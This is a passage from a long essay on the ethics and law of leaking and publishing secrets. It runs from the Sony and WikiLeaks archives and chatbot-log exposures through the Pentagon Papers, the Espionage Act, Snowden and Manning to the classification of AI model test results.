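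These files were hard to search, and the original postings soon disappeared. On 16 April 2015, WikiLeaks, a website that publishes confidential documents, put 173,132 of the emails and 30,287 other documents online with a search engine. TechCentral.ie's *Wikileaks publishes hacked Sony e-mails, documents* (2015) noted that the material included home addresses and personal phone numbers, and that a wide audience could now reach it easily for the first time. Until then, people had to look for the files on file-sharing sites, and a curious neighbour or future employer was probably less willing to do that than an identity thief.

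WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, argued that the archive showed how an influential corporation worked and "belongs in the public domain". Sony "vehemently" disagreed, according to DW's *Sony Pictures slams WikiLeaks over hacked data release* (2015). *In Case You Needed Another Reason to Look Askance at WikiLeaks* (Wittes, 2015) describes searching the archive for the words "dad" and "hospital", and concludes that Assange should be ashamed of himself.

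### What the public learned

Some of the files did matter to the public. They showed that the two leading actresses in *American Hustle* each received 7% of the film's profit, while three male co-stars each received 9% (The World, 2015). Of the 17 Sony employees with base pay above $1 million, one was a woman, a figure that identifies hardly anyone. Reporters also compared the pay of two named executives who shared a job title. This was more intrusive, and it was weaker evidence because the better-paid man had 25 years' experience in the industry (Fortune, 2014).

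The emails also suggested that the film industry's lobby had pushed Mississippi's attorney general to investigate Google. According to Fortune (2014), Google had suspected this for a year because the file properties of a document the attorney general sent showed that one of the lobby's lawyers had written it. EFF (2016), a digital rights group, describes the long court fight before he withdrew his 79-page subpoena in April 2016.

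Reporters had published both stories by December 2014, four months before WikiLeaks built its search engine. *WikiLeaks publishes Sony Archives* (Forno, 2015) reproduces the press release, in which WikiLeaks pointed to further material, including emails about getting around a $5,000 limit on corporate donations in order to give $50,000 to the New York governor's campaign. People searching the archive soon found that an actor had persuaded a public television programme to leave out a slave-owning ancestor, and the broadcaster concluded that the programme had broken its standards. The search engine therefore helped bring new information to light, but reporting these stories did not require publishing a child's diagnosis.

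### About ten dollars each

The former employees sued Sony because they had little hope of collecting anything from the hackers. They accused the studio of careless security and quoted an executive who had told a magazine in 2007 that he would not spend $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss. In *Michael Corona, et al v. Sony Pictures Entertainment, Inc* (2015), a federal judge in California let the main negligence claim go ahead. He compared the former employees to people exposed to toxic chemicals, who can sometimes recover the cost of medical monitoring, and held that they could claim what they had already spent on credit monitoring. The negligence claim did not cover general lost time, the risk of future identity theft, or the value of the information itself.

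In a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016), the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the judge to approve a settlement under which Sony would pay $2 million to people who had spent money or time protecting themselves, and up to $2.5 million for identity theft losses. Someone without receipts could expect about $50. The lawyers also asked for $3.49 million for fees and expenses. The settlement covered about 437,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement in Sony Pictures hacking case gets judge’s OK* (2016), because it included all current and former staff, whether or not the hackers had posted their data. Even if paid out in full, the two funds would come to about $10 per person covered.

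Sony also provided free identity protection until the end of 2017, but a Social Security number normally lasts a lifetime. The settlement did not compensate people for humiliation, so the parents of the child in the memo could claim the cost of a credit report but nothing for strangers having read about their child's treatment.

### What an AI company's archive would hold

An AI company's archive would contain two large collections of private conversations. The first is staff messages, in which people discuss failed tests alongside visas, pay, divorces and illnesses. The second is users' conversations with chatbots, and Sony had no equivalent of these. Sony's staff gave the studio information it needed to pay and insure them, whereas chatbot users volunteer things they may never have told anyone else.

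Conversations with chatbots can contain private information. In August 2026 researchers at Cybernews discovered that anyone on the internet could open files stored by 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives its customers access to many companies' chatbots. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the 17.6 million files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with users' birth dates and home addresses. Other logs came from the customer support chatbot of a company that makes sex dolls. Users had also uploaded what looked like private documents for a chatbot to analyse. The researchers told 302.ai on 11 August and found on 8 September that the storage had been closed. They had no evidence that anyone had copied the files for malicious purposes.

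The exposure was probably an accident, and the researchers described the files without posting them. Some of the documents discussed research on language models, but most of the material was what customers had typed, uploaded or generated. A campaigner who found the same storage while looking for evidence against AI companies would have learned almost nothing about how they handle danger.

### People nobody can ask

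Employees of an AI company agree to keep its secrets, sometimes under contracts as harsh as OpenAI's old exit agreements, and they usually accept that the company may monitor its systems. Neither agreement is consent to have their messages published. An engineer who knows that the security team may read her messages has accepted only a few extra readers, who have their own duty to be discreet.

Users have agreed to even less. A chatbot's terms may let the company store a conversation, check it for abuse or train a model on it, but they don't let the public read it. Other people mentioned in the files have agreed to nothing. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her suicidal brother reveals his condition as well as her own worry, and even if she agreed to publication, he would not have given his consent.

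A leaker can't ask everyone in the archive for consent. Writing to 10,000 people would reveal the leak, and many chat logs give no way to reach the people who wrote them. The publisher can only imagine whether they would agree if they understood the reason for publishing. Many engineers might accept the publication of a chat about a skipped safety test if their names were removed, but almost nobody would accept it for a message about a miscarriage. Imagined consent is more useful for deciding what to withhold than for justifying publication, because the person imagining it usually wants the answer to be yes.

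When a user's conversation is evidence of danger, someone can often give real consent to publishing it. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. Courts can also obtain conversations without publishing them. That November, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge told OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A court order restricts who may see them.

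### Contextual integrity

Privacy can't depend only on consent, because people pass on information about one another all the time without asking, and mostly do no wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this with her theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). For example, a doctor can discuss a patient's blood test with a specialist without violating the patient's privacy, but not with the patient's employer.

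*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five features. The last is the condition under which the information moves, and consent is only one of many possible conditions. The table applies these features to two messages that the same engineer might post in the same work chat.

| | Nobody ran the safety test | She has cancer |
|---|---|---|
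| Whom it concerns | Her team and its model | Her |
| Who sends it | The engineer | The engineer |
| Who receives it | Her team | Her team |
| Type of information | A decision at work | A diagnosis |
| Condition | In confidence, to get the work done | In confidence, so that colleagues can cover for her |

Publishing either message breaks the norms of the chat, since she wrote both for her team in confidence. For Nissenbaum, this creates a presumption against publishing, which can give way depending on who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and what the setting is for. Nissenbaum thinks, for example, that doctors may sometimes report a patient's illness to public health officials against the patient's wishes, because medicine also aims to stop disease from spreading.

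Publishing the message about the test has a similar justification. A safety team tests models to protect people outside the company, so warning those people serves the team's purpose. Publishing the diagnosis serves no workplace purpose and would lead her colleagues to hide their own illnesses. Neither a confidentiality agreement that covers every nonpublic fact nor a campaigner who posts the whole chat distinguishes between the two messages.

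The theory is less decisive about the test than about the illness. An executive could say that the chat is for finishing a product, and Nissenbaum accepts that people often disagree about what a setting is for. She also acknowledges the criticism that norms may survive because they suit the powerful. A company's custom of never telling outsiders about skipped tests looks like a good example.

Chatbots don't have settled norms yet, because they are new and people use them as a doctor, a diary and a search engine. But Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them. The same fear would make people less honest with a chatbot about their symptoms.

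A single message can also contain both kinds of information. Suppose the engineer wrote that nobody ran the test because she was having chemotherapy that day. Printing this would expose her illness, but leaving out the reason might make her look negligent. A newspaper could instead write that the person responsible was on leave.

Removing names often doesn't protect people's privacy, because readers can combine facts to identify them. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the priest's first penitent, which identifies him as the murderer. Sony's medical spreadsheet and salary list could expose people in the same way. In 2015 someone snooping through the archive had to think of a word to search for, but an AI model can now read an entire archive and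 compile a profile of everyone in it.

### Small beside extinction

Publishing private material alongside a memo about a skipped test adds nothing to the memo's warning, and may weaken it by competing for attention. Much of the coverage of the Sony files, for example, was about what executives had written about film stars. So even someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and who thinks a million exposed conversations matter little compared with eight billion deaths, has reason to leave the private material out.

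A better argument for posting everything is that nobody knows in advance which pages matter. One source may overlook a crucial message that thousands of strangers with a search engine may find, as they found the actor's request. Reporters can get most of this benefit with far less harm. For the Panama Papers in 2016, several hundred journalists searched 11.5 million files from a law firm that set up offshore companies. They published articles and a database of the companies and the people connected to them, but not the whole archive or its bank account details. The public has to trust the journalists' selection, which is a real drawback, though a large group from rival outlets is unlikely to suppress the same important story.

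### A world without secrets

Samuel Shadrach, who proposed publishing everything that hackers could take from technology companies, thinks the loss of privacy would have benefits of its own. He argues that if even the most powerful organisations could keep no secrets, people would know each one's aims and how it made decisions, and could shut down or replace any that did not share the public's values. He adds that leaders could earn trust more easily because they could no longer abuse it in secret.

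He accepts that weapons designs would become public too. In May 2025 he argued that threats from the existing nuclear powers, more than a lack of knowledge, keep other governments from building nuclear weapons, and that most biological weapons still need industrial production, which governments could monitor. If small groups could one day make such weapons, he would still weakly prefer openness, because everyone could see who was building them, but he would rather the world stopped that research first.

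The ideal of a world without secrets has some appeal. The science fiction writer David Brin made a milder case in *The Transparent Society* (1998), arguing that if the powerful are going to watch everyone else, everyone else should be able to watch them. But this depends on both sides being open. Publishing one AI company's archive exposes its staff and users to governments, employers and criminals who keep their own secrets. Even if a world without secrets were better, each archive published before then would make the people in it more vulnerable to those who still had their secrets.

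The people with the least power usually lose the most. The co-chair of Sony Pictures stepped down after her emails were leaked, and the studio then financed her new production company. Ordinary staff got identity protection and perhaps $50. *Private Lives Exposed as WikiLeaks Spills its Secrets* (2016), an Associated Press investigation carried by VOA, describes much worse harm from other archives. WikiLeaks had named teenage rape victims in two cases, and a Saudi citizen arrested for being gay, which is punishable by death in Saudi Arabia. Its collection of Saudi diplomatic cables held at least 124 medical files. A partly disabled Saudi woman asked, "What is the use of publishing my story?" after the files revealed that she had secretly gone into debt to support a sick relative.

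When a critic asked Shadrach how malicious people might use such information against peaceful ones, he replied that most people can generally act together to stop a few from attacking a few others. This assumes that the majority is on the victim's side. Where most people approve of punishing gay men, a public list of names helps the persecutors. His ideal of a world without secrets also fits badly with his hope for more direct democracy, because there would be no secret ballot, and an employer or a local gang could punish people for how they voted.

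### What a publisher risks

Under American law, private people can sue publishers for disclosing private facts. They must generally show that the publisher spread the facts widely, that a reasonable person would find the disclosure highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate concern with the facts. An employee could probably meet that standard over a posted diagnosis, but not over a message about a skipped test. The constitutional protection that the Supreme Court recognised in *Bartnicki* also depends on public concern. In 2016 a Florida jury ordered the website Gawker to pay $140 million for publishing part of a former wrestler's sex tape, and the company went bankrupt.

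Sony's lawyers told news organisations in December 2014 to destroy the stolen files, but the studio is not known to have sued any of them, or WikiLeaks. Sony also had a possible copyright claim, though copyright does not protect the people discussed in the emails. An expert cited in Scripps News' *WikiLeaks Refuses To Let Sony Hack Die, Posts Database* noted that a company keeps the copyright in its emails even if Assange says they are in the public domain.

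European data protection law is stricter. It has applied in its present form since 2018, covers nearly anything a publisher does with information about an identifiable person, and gives health information extra protection. People can claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. But the law requires member states to exempt journalism where this is necessary to protect free expression, and European courts define journalism broadly enough that it can include a private person posting a video online.

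The exemption does not cover everything a newspaper prints. A Finnish newspaper published the incomes of 1.2 million people, taken from records open to anyone at a tax office. The Finnish authorities banned it from publishing them on that scale, and in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia v. Finland* (2017) the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by fifteen votes to two. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in tax records, but not that printing them in bulk contributed to a public debate. Under that reasoning, a Dublin newspaper that published the memo about the skipped test without junior employees' names would have a good claim to the exemption, but a website that posted 144,000 strangers' chat logs would have almost none.

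## Government secrets: from the Pentagon Papers to WikiLeaks

An employee who leaks a company memo usually risks her job and a lawsuit, but someone who leaks an American defence secret risks up to ten years in prison on each count. Showing that the public needed to know is not a legal defence. Governments also have stronger reasons for secrecy than most companies, since a leaked troop movement or informant's name can get people killed. Some AI company staff already work with defence secrets, and more are likely to.

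### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave the New York Times most of a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which he had helped to write at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. He had first tried to get senators to release it, and he held back the volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks. The government sued to stop the Times, and then the Washington Post, from printing any more.

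Just over two weeks after the first lawsuit, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought courts could never stop the press from publishing news. William Brennan would have allowed a restraint only if the government proved that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. He suggested information that would set off a nuclear war might also qualify. Potter Stewart thought some of the papers should have stayed secret, but could not say that any of them would surely do "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

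The decision did not settle whether the government could punish the newspapers afterwards. Byron White voted for the newspapers, but he was confident that publication would do substantial damage and warned that they might still face criminal charges. Douglas replied that the most relevant part of the law forbids people to "communicate" defence secrets, not to publish them, and that Congress had rejected a version that covered publishing.

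The Nixon administration never tested White's suggestion. It did prosecute Ellsberg, but the judge ended the trial in 1973 because the government had ordered a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and had failed to disclose wiretaps. Ellsberg went free, and no jury ever decided whether he had broken the law.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Brennan's nuclear exception mattered eight years later, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that it was not really secret. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons. The government read the Act as covering even ideas that a private citizen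 had put together from public facts.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren, the federal judge, ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Only five countries had the bomb, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build one faster, though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement.

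Warren gave two main reasons. The first was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The second was that citizens didn't need to know how to build the bomb to debate nuclear policy.

The second reason is much stronger. It rests on the difference between technical and strategic information, and would apply just as well to the weights of a dangerous AI model. The first has the same weakness as Samuel Shadrach's case for publishing everything, but in reverse. Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be without estimating how likely each was. That reasoning would justify suppressing almost any secret about a weapon, because somebody can always imagine how it might contribute to a catastrophe.

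The order lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but a country that had would be unlikely to announce it. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

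Warren could stop one magazine from publishing, but he couldn't stop others from working out the same ideas. Model weights are different because nobody can reconstruct billions of numbers from interviews and library books. An order blocking their release could therefore succeed where Warren's failed if it came before the first copy went online, but even an hour later it would probably achieve nothing. The government would also need a legal basis for the order. Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI.

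### What the Espionage Act forbids

For most other defence secrets, prosecutors turn to the Espionage Act of 1917. The U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* contains the offences that matter most to leakers and publishers:

- Someone who holds defence information lawfully, such as an official, may not wilfully give it to a person who is not entitled to it.
- Someone who holds it without authorisation, such as a reporter, may not wilfully pass it on, or keep it instead of handing it back.
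- Nobody may obtain defence documents, knowing that the source broke the Act, with intent or reason to believe that they will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country.
- Nobody may conspire with others to do any of these things.

Each carries up to ten years in prison. Spying for a foreign government is a separate offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment or, in some cases, death.

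The Act is older than the modern classification system and does not depend on it. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a report for Congress, explains that the Act covers information only if it relates to national defence, which the Supreme Court has defined very broadly. The government must also have guarded the information closely, and its release must be at least potentially damaging. Classification alone doesn't prove that these requirements are met, but judges rarely question the government's view of the damage.

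A good motive is no defence. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet warship to a British defence magazine. He said he wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat and demand more defence spending, while prosecutors said he wanted money and a job at the magazine. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988 without having to settle his motive, because acting "wilfully" meant knowing that he was doing something the law forbade, whether or not he wished his country harm. In 2006 a judge required proof of bad faith in a case about secrets passed on by word of mouth, but later courts have not followed him.

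Public benefit is no defence either. Mulligan and Elsea report that, as of 2023, nobody had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the leak. One argument for such a strict rule is that an idealist who reveals an informant's name endangers the informant as much as a spy would. Another is that the government might have to disclose further secrets in court to prove that a leak did more harm than good. But the rule also applies when a leak reveals a crime and endangers nobody.

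The Espionage Act's wording gives publishers less protection than they have had in practice. Its offences apply to "whoever" commits them, and the 1971 Pentagon Papers decision protects newspapers only from being blocked from publishing in advance. *Bartnicki* protects publishers who had no part in illegally obtaining the material, but the Supreme Court has never applied it to a prosecution over defence secrets. In 2005 the government charged two lobbyists who had received secrets from a Pentagon analyst and passed them on, but it dropped the case in 2009. As of 2023 it had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing secrets.

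The government has other ways to pressure reporters. In January 2026 the FBI searched a Washington Post reporter's home before dawn and took her phone and computers. Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026) report in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* that a grand jury then indicted her alleged source on six counts, while neither she nor the newspaper faced charges. Such a search can expose a reporter's other sources even if she never faces charges.

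Two more leak cases followed in October. Prosecutors charged former FBI director James Comey over an alleged disclosure to the New York Times ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*, 2026). The FBI also arrested a contractor with a top-secret clearance whom it accuses of giving intelligence reports to a journalist at a small online publication (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

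### Snowden's reforms and the damage

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir," then added, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public.

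In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and the next month Congress banned it. Few leaks have led so directly to a change in the law. But the change was narrow, so Shadrach could fairly say that surveillance had not changed much overall. Snowden had also exposed surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies and, in the process, many Americans' messages. Congress renewed that law twice. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress was deadlocked, although the agencies expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027.

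The damage is much harder to assess. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee accused Snowden of taking about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to anyone's privacy, and of doing "tremendous damage" to national security. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because the committee published little evidence and the rest is classified. But some of the harm to American intelligence was plainly deliberate. Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of computers in China, and it is hard to see how that protected Americans from unlawful surveillance.

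Edward Snowden still faces two charges under the Espionage Act and one of stealing government property. Russia, where he has lived since 2013, made him a citizen in 2022 and does not extradite its citizens.

### The unredacted cables

Snowden let journalists choose what to publish. Three years earlier, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Baghdad, had given WikiLeaks far more material and kept much less control over its use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced* lists four nearly complete databases, which included about 90,000 reports from the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 from Iraq and 250,000 diplomatic cables.

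At first WikiLeaks shared the cables with newspapers, which removed the names of people at risk. In September 2011 it put the unredacted cables online. An encrypted copy was already circulating, and a book by two Guardian journalists had printed its password, so WikiLeaks argued that the cables were already public. That was partly true, but WikiLeaks made the names much easier to find, as it later did with Sony's emails.

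The people named in the cables included dissidents, journalists, religious leaders and human rights advocates who had talked to American diplomats in confidence. One was Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian reporter whom a cable identified in connection with a government plan to arrest journalists. He fled the country after officials questioned him about his source.

Nobody has shown that the disclosures got anyone killed, and the general who led the Pentagon's review testified in 2013 that he knew of no such death. The release still wasn't harmless, because exile is a serious harm. American officials had also warned some of the people at risk and helped others to move, so WikiLeaks can't take credit for their survival.

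A military court acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most of the other charges, including several under the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2017 after seven years in custody. Obama's officials had decided not to charge Julian Assange because they could not see how to do so without treating journalism as a crime. The Trump administration charged him, and from 2019 he was held in a London prison while he fought extradition.

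In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose defence secrets, and a judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already served. He told the judge that he had encouraged his source while working as a journalist and had believed the First Amendment protected this, according to OPB's *WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange is free, ending years-long legal saga* (2024).

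The plea left open the most important legal question, whether publication alone violates the Act. Prosecutors had originally included charges based purely on putting documents online, but the bargain ended the case before any American court could decide the question, as Rottman explains in *A resolution in the Julian Assange case*. A plea doesn't bind other courts, but it may still encourage prosecutors, since many reporters also urge sources to hand over documents.

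Rottman also considers redaction irrelevant to the charges. Under the wording of the Act, an editor who spends weeks removing informants' names has no better defence than a website that removes none. Redaction is probably the most important moral difference between the two, and a law that ignored it would give publishers no legal reason to redact. However, the prosecutors in Assange's case did stress the unredacted names when they explained why he was not an ordinary journalist.

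### Sagar: can a leaker know enough?

Even careful leakers face the objection that they lack the authority to decide what should be made public. Voters choose the government that makes those decisions, and nobody elected Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor, to overrule it.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar takes this objection seriously in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), but doubts that the official alternatives work. Judges defer to the executive on national security because they lack the expertise to second-guess it. Legislators depend on the executive for information and often can't discuss what they learn, as Wyden's silence illustrates. That leaves leaks as one of the few real checks on secret abuses of power.

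Sagar also thinks leaks are a dangerous check. An official usually sees only part of a programme, and what looks like abuse may be justified by information she hasn't seen. If she stays anonymous, the public cannot tell whether she is exposing wrongdoing or attacking a rival. He therefore wants a leaker to have clear and convincing evidence of an abuse, avoid a disproportionate threat to public safety, disclose as little as possible, and come forward by name.

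Snowden gave his name, but his case shows how hard it can be to meet Sagar's condition about evidence. A secret court had repeatedly approved the phone records programme, and some members of Congress knew about it, so a reasonable insider in 2013 could have concluded that it was legal. Snowden thought otherwise, and two years later the appeals court agreed with him, but the condition concerns the evidence he had when he acted. His best evidence of an abuse was that officials had misled the public, which he could establish without settling whether the programme was legal.

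Snowden does much worse on the amount disclosed. The first article relied on a single court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its records, and publishing that order would come close to meeting all of Sagar's conditions. But Snowden took an archive too large for anyone to read, which does not come close to meeting them all, even if the journalists published only a small part of it.

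### Delmas: taking a power that belongs to the state

Candice Delmas, the philosopher who defends some covert lawbreaking, is more sympathetic to leakers than Sagar is, but she accepts that they have no authority to leak. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" because the leaker takes over the state's power to decide what stays secret, much as a vigilante who punishes a thief takes over the job of the courts. Delmas thinks this is normally wrong, even if no harm results, but can be justified when the leak exposes serious wrongdoing, or policies that citizens ought to be able to debate, and when the leaker is careful about what she takes and whom she gives it to.

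Manning passes this test for some of what she leaked. The video of the helicopter attack in Baghdad showed American soldiers killing civilians, including two Reuters employees, and Reuters had officially requested it without success. She told the court that she had approached the Washington Post and the New York Times before WikiLeaks, which suggests she thought about who should receive the material.

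The cables are different because Manning could not have known whom the collection named. Reading all 250,000 at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take 521 days. She had read some and believed that the collection would embarrass the government without doing serious harm. She took over the state's power to protect the people named in the cables, then left it to Assange. The newspapers that worked with WikiLeaks used that power carefully for a while, but she had no way to make Assange do the same.

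Delmas's account explains why the size of a leak matters even when nobody gets hurt. If a leaker can justify taking the state's power only by using it responsibly, she can't justify taking more of it than she can use responsibly.

### Benkler: let a jury decide afterwards

Sagar and Delmas both leave the leaker to apply their conditions to herself. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler would have a court apply similar ones. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), he proposes a criminal defence for people who meet three conditions:

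1. They reasonably believe that they are exposing a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance.
2. They take steps to avoid imminent, substantial harm that would outweigh the benefit.
3. They use a channel that is likely to bring the information to the public.

Journalists who publish the material could also use the defence. Benkler includes error and incompetence because security agencies make mistakes like any other large organisation, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder to correct.

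When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the papers, the prosecution objected, and the judge would not let him answer. Under Benkler's proposed defence, the trial would have centred on his reasons. He would probably have won, because the papers documented years of official deception, he had kept back the volumes he considered most sensitive, and he had gone to a newspaper. Prosecutors could have cited White's belief that publication would do substantial damage, but Douglas pointed out that nothing in the papers was more recent than 1968.

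Under this proposal, a verdict would come too late to protect anyone the leak has endangered. A leaker might also misjudge what a jury will think, and the government might abandon a case because it could not prove the damage without revealing more secrets. Still, this proposal answers the objection about authority better than the other two. The leaker makes the first decision, but she has to defend it before citizens who have not already taken her side, and she goes to prison if she fails to persuade them. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

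The objection about authority is also much weaker against employees who leak from private companies, because the executives, like the employees, are unelected. The engineer who leaks the memo about the skipped safety test still breaks a promise to her company, and that matters, but she isn't overruling a decision that voters delegated to anyone. She would be if the memo had become a government secret.

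### When AI work becomes a government secret

The American government can't classify a company's information just because it is dangerous. The executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A company's memo about a skipped test on a commercial chatbot normally meets none of these conditions. The Espionage Act doesn't strictly require classification, but prosecutors would still struggle to show that the government had closely guarded a memo it had never seen.

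| What the engineer gives a reporter | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| The memo about a commercial model | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| The same memo about a model her company is adapting under a classified military contract | Up to ten years under the Espionage Act |
| Classified results from the government's own tests of a commercial model | Up to ten years under the Espionage Act |
| A model's accurate instructions for designing a nuclear weapon | Prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act, even if nobody has classified them |

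The Act's rules on gathering information can also cover research that a company does for the government. They protect places where anyone is developing equipment for use in war under a government contract, which could include part of an AI company's office. But they apply only to people who intend the information to be used against the United States or for another country's benefit, or have reason to believe it will be, so they are aimed more at spies than at worried staff.

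The laws that protect private employees from retaliation generally don't cover giving classified material to the press. An employee with a security clearance may be able to take her concern to an agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. These bodies can lawfully examine the evidence, but Sagar's doubts about official oversight apply to them too.

The test results in the table are no longer hypothetical. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and deciding which models the system should cover. Morrison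 Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the NSA's director has a role in this process.

The order rules out using this system to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. But companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. About two weeks later, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, as Lau and colleagues recount.

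The order's effect on company staff is much less clear. It makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" and "nondisclosure" requirements, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). These requirements seem meant mainly to stop officials and their contractors from leaking the companies' secrets. Under the ordinary rules, though, anyone at a company who sees classified results needs a clearance and must sign a lifelong promise to the government not to disclose them. An engineer who had never seen the results could describe what she had learned from the company's own tests without revealing a government secret, but her confidentiality agreement with the company would still bind her.

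The June order is much narrower than the classification Shadrach predicted, because it covers the government's assessments and not the companies' research. But that boundary may be hard to maintain once officials and engineers test the same model together. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and a leaked memo revealed that Sam Altman did not consider this the company's preferred approach. Whoever leaked the memo may have broken a promise to OpenAI, and the same leak could have been a federal crime if officials had classified their discussions with the company.

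Classifying these tests would keep hazardous details from attackers, but it could also protect a company from embarrassment. If the company released a model despite alarming results, an employee who told the public about them would risk prison, but she would risk only her job for revealing the company's own test of the same ability.

The scientists who filed a brief in the *Progressive* case foresaw this kind of conflict. According to Warren, they warned that a technology such as genetic engineering might one day produce both means of destruction that nobody should publish and policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. They thought the two sides could work out a compromise better outside court. In a compromise over AI, the government could announce whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and classify only the testers' methods.
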